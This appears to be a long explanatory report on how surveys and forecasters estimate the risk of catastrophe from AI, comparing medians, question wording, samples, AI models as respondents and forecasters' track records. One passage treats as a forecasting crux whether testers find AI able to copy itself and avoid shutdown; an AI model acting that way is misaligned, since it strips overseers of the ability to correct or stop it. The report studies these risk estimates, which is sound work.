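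In a market, the same shares can push the price the other way. An investor who would lose half their wealth in an AI accident might value an extra dollar twice as much if the accident happens as if it doesn't. If they think the accident has a 5% chance, they should be willing to pay up to 9.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 when it happens, because the contract insures them against the loss. An owner of AI shares could have a reason to state a probability below their real estimate in public and pay a price above it on an exchange.

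The gap between employees' estimates and outsiders' doesn't measure the bias from financial interests, because people who think the risk is high may refuse to work at AI companies. A better comparison would follow the same people before and after they sold their shares or left, although they might change their minds for other reasons. Past predictions, including those of company leaders, can also reveal a consistent bias. Until the bias has been measured, a pooler can ask respondents to disclose their financial interests, then calculate the forecast with and without those who have large ones. A larger shareholding should not give a person's forecast more weight.

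## Surveys of AI risk: how far the estimates diverge and how they are pooled now

Markets can't price an AI catastrophe directly, so nearly all published estimates come from surveys. Their medians range from 0.38% to 25%, partly because respondents disagree about AI and partly because organisers asked different people about different events.

The largest source is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts published the 2024 round in September 2026. The announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" but gives no probability of extinction, so the figures below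 are from 2023.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's panel (LEAP) as a monthly survey of experts and the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, and its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. In February 2026, the organisers of a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed the attendees, 59 of whom agreed to make their answers public.

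Two sources use AI models as forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that combines the forecasts of four leading models. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models one of the ESPAI questions.

The earliest figures in the table come from the XPT, where 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters or experts, then in mixed teams. A dash means the headline results give only a median.

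| Survey | Who answered | Event | Horizon | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | – |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | Same | 2100 | 3% | – |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1% | – |
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | Same | 2100 | 12% | – |
| ESPAI, autumn 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" because of AI | None | 5% | 16.2% |
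| ESPAI, autumn 2023 | 661 AI researchers | Same, because humans can't control AI | None | 10% | 19.4% |
| ESPAI, autumn 2023 | 655 AI researchers | Same, because of AI | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 attendees | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 2050 | 2% | – |
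| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Experts | Same | 2100 | 5% | – |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Experts | Same, if AI progress by 2030 is slow | 2100 | 2% | – |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | Experts | Same, if AI progress by 2030 is rapid | 2100 | 10% | – |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 4 AI models | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people | 2050 | 6% | – |
| AIRO, September 2026 | 4 AI models | Same | 2100 | 12.3% | – |
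| Kauk, November 2026 | 241 AI models | First ESPAI question, word for word | None | 10% | 10.2% |

### Disagreement or a different question

People who answer the same question still disagree widely. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of answers to the first ESPAI question ran from 0% to 70%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that in 2023 worried experts gave 20% and skeptics gave 0.12% in answer to a single question. Better wording would not remove gaps like these. But the medians in the table differ much less than individual answers do, and the choice of question matters a lot when comparing them.

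LEAP and AIRO count deaths, while ESPAI and the safety leaders' survey also count a permanent loss of human power. Between LEAP and ESPAI, a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless would count only in ESPAI, while an AI-designed pandemic that killed a billion people but from which humanity recovered would count only in LEAP. Because each survey covers outcomes the other excludes, no formula converts one figure into the other.

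The XPT shows how much the definition can matter, because the same groups forecast both mass death and extinction. The AI experts' median falls from 12% for mass death to 3% for extinction, and the superforecasters' from 2.1% to 0.38%. AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* on the ESPAI's methods that nobody knows how much of the survey's figure is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other outcomes. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment a significant further risk.

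When the threshold for harm is much lower, the usual order of the groups reverses. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's participants how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters therefore don't give low probabilities to every kind of AI harm. Some participants who doubted that a catastrophe would reach 10% of the population expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

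The safety leaders' question also covers every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics unrelated to AI. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 10% from any cause and 5% from AI. Most of the leaders' 25% is probably risk from AI, given what they work on, but their survey doesn't separate AI from other causes.

The gap between AIRO and the LEAP experts depends partly on the time horizon. For the period to 2030 they nearly agree, at 0.47% and 0.3%, but by 2050 AIRO's figure is three times the experts'. The models and the experts differ mainly about the 2030s and 2040s, so scores on questions that resolve in the next year or two will be weak evidence of who is right.

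LEAP's conditional questions show how much risk estimates could depend on the pace of progress. The experts' median is 2% in the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% in the rapid one, where it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. If two people accept these medians and treat the two scenarios as the only possibilities, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%, their overall estimates are 2.8% and 9.2%. Disagreement about pace alone cannot separate them by more than a factor of five, whereas the two camps in the 2023 project differed by a factor of more than 160.

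It is hard to tell from LEAP how likely the experts think rapid progress is. An earlier wave asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most resembled the rapid scenario, and the average expert expected 23%. The institute first reported this as an ordinary probability, then corrected the wording after readers objected, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* recounts. An expected share differs from a probability because someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and so give no chance to a majority choosing it.

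### Small changes of wording

AI Impacts randomly gave each ESPAI respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, so comparing the answers measures the effect of wording. The version about humans failing to control AI covers only some of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its answers should be lower than the general version's, but their mean was 3.2 percentage points higher. With samples of this size, chance would produce so large a difference less than 1% of the time. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which could be due to chance.

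For a fourth question, the respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9%. Assuming such powerful AI should either raise the estimate or leave it unchanged, yet 9% is well below the 14–19% from the direct questions. Respondents probably gave the worst outcome a lower probability because they also had to assign some to good outcomes.

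These effects are small compared with one that Karger and colleagues found among college graduates. One group, asked for a percentage, gave a median estimate of 5% for existential risk from AI. Another group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate was about 1 in 15 million.

AI Impacts doubts that its 5% figure is a clumsy way of expressing a tiny number. Someone who believed 0.0001% and wanted to type a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and have presumably seen other examples of rare events, also give similar or somewhat higher figures. These are good answers to the worry about rounding, but they don't show what researchers would say after seeing the lightning example. AI Impacts could find out by giving that example to half of its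 next sample.

Other surveys have produced somewhat different medians for similar questions. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome in both 2016 and 2022, and 2% from another team that used slightly different wording.

### Who gets the questionnaire

Estimates can depend as much on which experts are asked as on which event they forecast. Experts in both the XPT and LEAP estimated the probability that AI would kill over 10% of people by 2100. The XPT's AI experts put it at 12% in 2022, and LEAP's experts put it at 5% in 2026, even though AI had become far more capable in between.

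The two panels are made up of different kinds of people. Of the 277 experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. In the XPT, 42% of the experts had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This difference between the panels is probably the main reason LEAP's figure is lower, although the XPT's experts had also spent months discussing the question.

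An extreme estimate comes from a survey of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, taken before the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5%, three times the researchers' 16.2%. Some of the gap may come from the question, which was adapted from ESPAI with slightly different wording and ranges to choose from, and some from advances in AI since 2023. But people who go to an event on existential risk are also more likely to be worried about it. The same is true of people who lead work on AI safety, so the 59 safety leaders' median of 25% describes their community rather than AI researchers in general.

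In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, only self-declared experts rated severity, but all participants picked three top concerns from the 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity and 8th as a concern. The researchers suggest that participants' concerns may reflect how salient a risk is outside their own field, or considerations that the severity scale left out.

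### The dispute over ESPAI

ESPAI has the most systematic sample of these surveys. AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could contact who had published at any of six venues in the previous year, about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. Critics object both to who answered and to the questions.

One reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary by the survey's lead researcher, Grace, argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about AI and may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts replied that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that it paid people to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them.

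The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them had answered above the median, removing them would only lower the median to the answer previously at the 45th percentile, which AI Impacts reports is still 5%. The headline figure therefore can't be due to enthusiasts for AI safety.

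It is harder to rule out the opposite problem, that people dismissive of the risk refused to take part. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read the questions and declined. If everyone who left would have answered 0%, the median for all who looked would be at about the 41st percentile of the recorded answers. On the question about long-run outcomes, 42% of answers were below 5%, so the median would drop to just under 5%. That is a worst-case assumption, and many of those who left did so before reaching the page that mentions extinction.

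Far more people never looked at all, and hardly anything is known about their views. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve did, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Differences between groups offer a little more evidence. Women took part at 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and gave higher risks. These two biases have opposite effects, and women make up only about a tenth of the field.

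A low response rate could make a survey's estimate too high or too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The 5% median is probably roughly right for the people AI Impacts invited, but a true median of 2% or 3% wouldn't be surprising.

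Dietterich objected to the survey's content, saying that some questions require people to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything. The question about long-run outcomes does, but the three extinction questions do not. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, made the stronger criticism that the extinction questions don't specify a mechanism. If one person imagines an engineered virus and another a slow transfer of power to machines, they are estimating different things, and their pooled estimate is hard to interpret.

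Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, pointed out that the six venues leave out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others noted that organisations that promote effective altruism fund AI Impacts. AI Impacts replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any funder, and that much of what it raised for the survey went to respondents. Readers can also check for slanted questions themselves, because the wording is published and the questions were randomly assigned.

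### Models as respondents

The AI models' estimates vary far less than people's. In Kauk's study, estimates from the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, and the standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23 for the researchers. If the 241 estimates were independent, the mean of 10.2% would have a standard error of 0.3 points.

The models' estimates aren't independent. Kauk notes that 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and that published answers to the question may be in the training data. The models had no web access, so they could only have learned of these sources in training. Newer models agreed with one another even more closely than older ones did, perhaps because they share more data or similar alignment methods. Their consensus may therefore mostly reflect human opinion, though not exactly, since 10% is neither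 the researchers' median nor their mean.

The choice of models also affects the estimate. Kauk estimates that a typical model costing $0.03 per million input tokens gives a risk of 7.0%, while one costing $16 gives 13.2%. Price is a rough guide to capability, so a panel of the strongest models will tend to produce a higher estimate than a panel of cheap ones.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses the four models with the highest scores on an index of capabilities, with only one allowed per model family. At its launch, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The four models therefore came from only two companies, and models from the same company may share training data and methods. According to AIRO, each model searches the web and does its own research before it answers. Searching makes the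 forecasts more current, but all four models can find the same published surveys.

Even so, they disagreed. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

### How the organisers pool the answers

Nearly every headline figure is an unweighted median. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes separate medians for LEAP's experts, superforecasters and members of the public, so readers who want one number must combine the groups themselves. AIRO takes the unweighted median of its four models. Kauk averages five runs of each model and counts every model equally, so a developer with twenty models has twenty times the influence of a developer with one. None of these headline figures gives more weight to people with better records, although XPT and LEAP participants have made other forecasts that have since resolved.

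Grace and colleagues pool dates and extinction risk differently in the same paper. For dates, they fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves, which is a linear pool and makes their headline date sensitive to people with unusual views. For extinction, they report both the mean and the median, but the famous 5% is the median, which is not sensitive to such views.

The ESPAI answers are skewed, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half of the respondents said 5% or less, so the lower half adds at most 2.5 points to the mean, and the upper half must average at least 27%. The summary "researchers think there is a 5% chance" describes the median respondent and leaves out the many who think the danger is several times greater.

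The median does not depend on how far above 5% the higher answers are. It would still be 5% if everyone who answered above 5% had said 6%, or if they had all said 100%. The mean would be below 6% in the first case and above 40% in the second, and a policymaker would want to know which case they were in.

Medians also tend to land on round numbers, which can exaggerate differences and hide change. The median is 5% for the general ESPAI question and 10% for the one about losing control, but the means differ by only a fifth. The general median stayed at 5% from 2022 to 2023, even though the date by which respondents gave human-level AI an even chance moved 13 years earlier. Either researchers saw no link between how soon human-level AI arrives and how dangerous it is, or many of them were using 5% to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about".

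The mean has its own weakness, because some people say 50% when they have no idea. If one respondent in ten did this, their answers would contribute 5 percentage points to the mean. They would look the same as answers from people who had thought about the question and judged the odds to be even. AI Impacts could separate the two groups by asking respondents how sure they are of their estimates. This would be a better use of self-reported confidence than turning it directly into a weight.

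The median of a handful of forecasts can be higher than the mean. AIRO's median of 6% for 2050 is the average of the two middle models' forecasts. The lowest and highest forecasts are 1.5% and 7.5%, so the mean of all four is 5.25%.

Readers also cannot safely do arithmetic with medians, because dividing one published median by another may give a ratio that matches no respondent's answers. To find AI's share of all catastrophic risk, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the ratio for each respondent and then took the median, which was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress.

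### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026 a few individuals' estimates drew far more attention than any survey. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from nine experts, many of them prompted by Coxon's posts. One of those posts had more than 24 million views. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

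Averaging these statements or comparing them with the ESPAI median would be a mistake, because they concern different events over different periods and some have no number attached. They also reached the public because they were alarming. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.5% has little reason to resign over it, and a post giving that estimate would not get 24 million views.

Nobody knows how many colleagues would have disagreed, either. If the leading companies employ 2,000 researchers, the nine warnings could reflect a view held by 20 of them or by 1,500. Most of the nine spoke after Coxon did, so their warnings are not nine independent pieces of evidence about when people in the field become alarmed.

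The warnings do show that some people who know the most advanced systems well are very worried, which a median of 5% can hide. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. An anonymous survey of everyone at these companies, with a published response rate, could test that claim and show how common the fear is.

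## Scored forecasts of AI progress: does accuracy show whose risk estimates to trust?

Some of the people who estimated the risk from AI also forecast how fast AI would improve, and many of those forecasts can now be scored. If the more accurate forecasters tended to agree about the risk of catastrophe, anyone pooling the forecasts would have a reason to give their risk estimates more weight.

### The first XPT scores

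The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The questions were about AI progress, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

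The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to the outcomes that later occurred. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Top AI score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Top AI score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Top AI score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
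| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Neither group expected these results, but the experts gave them higher probabilities. Dividing the experts' probability for an outcome by the other group's shows how strongly that outcome favours the experts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but this is valid only if the outcomes were independent. All four depended on language models improving quickly over the same three years. If they count as a single outcome, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

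The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their more accurate AI forecasts may partly reflect a habit of expecting a lot from their own field.

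Pooling helped more than choosing between the groups. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. It probably beat a rule that assumes no change, but it did not beat one that extends the current trend. Individuals beat neither rule. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) recounts a similar result from Tetlock's older study of political experts, in which specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields and to beat simple extrapolation from base rates.

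The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What 38 questions can establish

Thirty-eight questions are too few to tell good forecasters apart. Under the earlier example's assumptions, the difference between two people's average Brier scores would have a standard error of 0.024, so the gap would have to be at least about 0.048 to be statistically significant.

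This also helps to explain how the groups could tie overall but differ so much on AI. If the four AI outcomes were scored as yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters would have an average Brier penalty of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Averaged over all 38 questions, that difference comes to 0.025, which is about one standard error and can be offset by a few climate questions.

The finding about risk is somewhat firmer, because it comes from comparing people within a large group. If the institute scored all 169 participants, an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% range of about −0.15 to 0.15. Luck in the scores makes any real link look weaker. If half of the variation in people's scores was luck, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.21 to 0.21. The data are therefore evidence against a strong link between short-run accuracy and views on risk, but a modest one could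 exist in either direction.

Other XPT questions resolve in 2030, and some could strongly favour one group. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, while experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

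### Forecasts made since 2025

Newer forecasts cover AI in more detail. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with what happened. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025. The table combines his figures with the institute's. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take humans.

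| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| METR task length | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026; median superforecaster: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
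| Work tasks done with AI help | Most of the panel: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still too low. However, the result for hard programming problems is weaker evidence than it seems. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that it is based on 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five.

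The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million prizes, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that its median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to do so by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) recounts that top human and AI forecasters had that summer given a 5% chance of AI doing so in 2026.

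Scoring forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates this pattern. If someone forecasts a benchmark score for the end of 2026, the forecast is proved too low as soon as a model beats that score, perhaps in March, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year is over. A list of forecasts that have already failed will therefore contain mostly underestimates. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may still turn out too high.

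A survey with a fixed deadline avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Most found the survey through a newsletter or posts on X, and three-quarters gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against a result of 40.7%) and on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. It was too low on a cybersecurity benchmark (62%, against 82%) and too high on a software benchmark (88%, against 80.9%). Their largest error was on AI companies' revenue, which they expected to reach $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

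So a group of worried people can forecast benchmarks well a year ahead. Those in the group who expected human-level AI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Some of the fastest forecasts predicted more rapid progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own development and reaching superintelligence within about two and a half years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Todd judges that company leaders were also a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months.

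### Superforecasters change their minds

Superforecasters no longer stand out as the group that expects slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, with its eighth, in April and May 2026. Participants in both waves rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

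| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters started lower than the experts, moved almost twice as far, and were still slightly below them. They expected some milestones sooner than the experts did. Their median date for AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for the experts. For AGI, the medians were 2047 and 2050. The AGI dates are conditional on a majority of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median person in each group thought 80% likely.

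A pooler who discounts superforecasters because of their 2022 forecasts is therefore penalising them for views that many of them may have given up. Their XPT median of 0.38% for extinction from AI also dates from 2022, before these changes. The forecasting tournaments gave good reason to favour recent forecasts, and the same applies to risk estimates. Getting a new estimate from the same people would be more useful than reweighting an old one.

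### Does foreseeing fast progress earn weight on risk?

People who foresaw fast AI progress have some claim to more weight when risk forecasts are pooled. They may understand AI better, and rapid progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems. The LEAP experts' median estimate of the risk of mass death by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. A forecaster who gave a low risk estimate because they expected slow progress should raise it if AI then improved quickly.

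But the expected speed of AI progress explains only part of the disagreement about risk. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that participants in the tournament agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with 11 skeptics and 11 worried experts, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the worried experts gave 88%. If the skeptics became certain of this and changed nothing else, their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

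The project identified four main disagreements:

- how long AI will take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant field
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger

A record of forecasting benchmarks mainly helps in judging AI timelines, on which the camps are far apart. The median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median skeptic expected this by 2450. Accurate forecasts of FrontierMath scores slightly support the earlier date, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems will have dangerous goals or whether governments will react in time.

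Organisers can use the record more precisely by correcting only each person's forecast of how fast AI will progress. Suppose a superforecaster puts the risk at 0.2% if progress is slow and 2% if it is rapid, and gives rapid progress a 10% chance. Their overall estimate is 0.38%. If people with better records on AI put the chance of rapid progress at 60%, substituting that figure more than triples the estimate, to 1.28%, without assuming that those who were right about speed are also right about the rest. This method requires organisers to ask for the risk under each scenario, as LEAP now does.

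A forecaster's record on the speed of AI progress may also rest on very little evidence. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look skilled in any period when progress is rapid, and most of the scored forecasts cover the same few years. To tell foresight from enthusiasm, scorers need forecasters who also predicted where AI would disappoint. Todd, for example, correctly expected AI to have had little effect on economic growth and employment by now.

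### Why risk leaves no record

Scoring the risk estimates themselves would avoid this problem, but it would take too many tries. Suppose one forecaster says 0.4% and another says 5%, which are roughly the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction and the AI researchers' median for extinction or disempowerment. Each time the event could have happened and did not, the evidence shifts toward the first forecaster by a factor of 0.996/0.95, or about 1.05. After n comparable and independent chances without the event, the ratio is

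(0.996 / 0.95)ⁿ

| Chances without the event | Evidence in favour of the 0.4% forecaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 30 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 60 | 17 to 1 |
| 100 | 113 to 1 |

If the true probability were 5%, there would still be a 4.6% chance that the event never occurred in 60 tries. It would therefore take about 60 uneventful tries to rule out 5% at the usual significance level. A single occurrence would favour the second forecaster by 12.5 to 1, cancelling most of the evidence from those 60 tries.

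A forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 can be tested only once, and reaching 2100 safely would favour a skeptic who said 0.4% over someone who said 5% by only 1.05 to 1. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, a decade without a catastrophe favours the skeptic by about 1.006 to 1. The camps in the 2023 project were much further apart, at 0.12% and 20%. Even so, it would take about 13 such tests, rather than one, to separate them as clearly as 60 would separate 0.4% from 5%.

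The 2023 skeptics and the worried experts disagreed partly about whether AI is comparable to earlier technologies that people feared, such as nuclear power or genetic engineering. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts reasoned from cases where a more intelligent species arrived and less intelligent ones died out. Using earlier technologies as extra historical cases, for example by counting 60 harmless inventions as 60 chances for an AI catastrophe, assumes that the skeptics chose the right comparison.

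Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe forecasting existential risk as having "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies". In place of that feedback, researchers have tried rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' estimates, or looking for nearer events that would change people's minds about the risk.

### Rewarding people for predicting other forecasters

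Under reciprocal scoring, organisers pay forecasters according to how closely they predict the median forecast of a separate, skilled group. That forecast is available immediately, so organisers can score people without waiting for the event. They hope that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to examine the evidence carefully yourself. This is most plausible when the groups can't communicate and nobody has published a well-known estimate.

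AI risk meets neither condition well. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 5% but expects the other group's median to be 0.4%. If the payment falls with the squared distance from that median, the forecaster should answer 0.4%. The method then measures what people know about the other group's opinions, which several published surveys already report.

The method is also circular. If two groups predict each other and both expect 0.4%, everyone who answers 0.4% gets a perfect score, and the same would be true at 5% or 50%, so the scores cannot show which figure is right. Who does well also depends on which group people are asked to predict. The method rewards answers near 0.38% if the target is superforecasters, and near 3% if it is the XPT's AI experts. A pooler who turned these scores into weights would favour whichever group the organisers had decided to trust.

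The XPT used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. This gave participants a reason to learn how the other group thought but no reason to agree with it, and the two groups' estimates of extinction risk remained a factor of about eight apart. Reciprocal scoring may still encourage people to work harder on a question. An organiser could test whether it improves accuracy on questions that resolve soon, but the results would not show which group's forecasts to use for questions that never resolve.

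### Questions that would change minds

In a 2023 project published in 2024, the institute looked for nearer-term events that would bring the two camps closer to agreement. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31. Participants proposed "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100.

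One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability did not seem to be strong cruxes, though most of the forecasts scored so far are about them.

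A made-up example shows why a crux tends to close so little of the gap.

| | Skeptic | Worried expert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 points |
| Chance that testers find the dangerous abilities | 40% | 80% | |
| Risk estimate if they do | 0.27% | 21% | 20.7 points |
| Risk estimate if they don't | 0.02% | 16% | 16.0 points |

An observer who gives the finding a 60% chance should expect a gap of 18.8 points afterwards, about 5% less than today's 19.9. The gap shrinks on average only because the two people give the finding different chances. If they gave it the same chance, each person's possible future estimates would average to their present one, and the expected gap would equal today's.

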